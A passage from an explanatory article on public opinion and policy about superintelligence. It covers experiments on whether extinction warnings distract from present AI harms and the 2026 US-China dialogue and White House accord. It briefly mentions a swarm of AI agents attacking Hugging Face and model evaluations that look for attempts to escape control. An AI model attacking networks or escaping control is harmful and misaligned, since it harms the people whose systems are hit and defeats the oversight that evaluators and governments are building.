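The British figure appears to show support for an outright ban, though few respondents are likely to have considered what enforcing one would require. Support might fall if the question mentioned foreign inspectors or slower medical research, or rise if it mentioned extinction. Neither poll shows whether people care enough about the subject to change their vote.

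All the surveys with known dates were also done before the summer of 2026. The attack on Hugging Face and the remarks by Altman and Musk that July brought what Fortune (2026) called fresh attention to the singularity, but these surveys can't show how the public responded.

### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics argue that attention is limited, so warnings about extinction take it away from biased software, fraud and surveillance, whether or not people believe the warnings. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* applies this argument to governments, citing American rules for very large models, Britain's decision to set up a task force on extreme risks, and the part of the EU's AI Act that deals with future dangers. It concludes that political energy concentrates on speculative systems.

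Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of existential risk distracts the public from AI's immediate harms (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick favourable results afterwards. They showed some participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, and showed others headlines about its present effects on society or about its benefits. They then asked participants how much various risks of AI worried them.

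The headlines about catastrophe made people worry more about it without reducing their concern about present harms. People in every group were already much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe. The study had so many participants that it would probably have detected a large distraction effect.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, in which a person has a fixed amount of worry to share out. But it comes from a brief exposure to headlines, so it can't show what years of such coverage would do. It also doesn't answer Noema's complaint, because even if a person can worry about extinction and discrimination at the same time, a parliament has limited time for debate and an official with one budget for AI has to divide it. Testing that complaint would require comparing what legislators, editors and funders did before and after the warnings became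 prominent.

Baum (2016) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that people who worry about present AI and people who worry about superintelligence could support many of the same measures. Outside testing of AI models is a plausible example, because an evaluator with access to a model can look for both discrimination and attempts to escape control. Other measures compete because they address only one of these concerns. For example, a treaty that counted AI chips would not help someone who was refused a loan by a faulty program.

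### "Super Intelligence" becomes an official term

By September 2026 the term "super intelligence" was appearing in the titles of government agreements. On 25 September, after a summit between President Trump and President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The United States said both sides had agreed on the term. Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, but its own statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

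The dialogue commits the two governments to talk, with the next exchange due by November, but it doesn't limit anyone's chips, training runs or models. The channel for incidents could still be valuable. If a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese network, officials in Beijing would have someone to ask before concluding that Washington had ordered it.

Four days later, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and, on the same day, vowed never to "stifle" AI.

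The auditors could matter most, because outsiders can't check most of what AI companies publish about themselves. The auditors' influence will depend on who chooses them, what they are allowed to see, and whether they can publish what they find. A company that dislikes its auditor's conclusions can leave the accord without breaking any law.

Trump had said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, 2026). Clayton can draw on the intelligence agencies' knowledge of foreign AI projects, but the accord gives him no power to fine a company or delay a model.

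MIRI wanted governments to discuss superintelligence, and they now do, under that name. It also wanted them to shut down the most advanced AI development, but neither agreement provides for that. The accord did not satisfy everyone who signed it or stop the campaign against the companies. Amodei's call for binding rules and the non-profits' lawsuit both followed in November.
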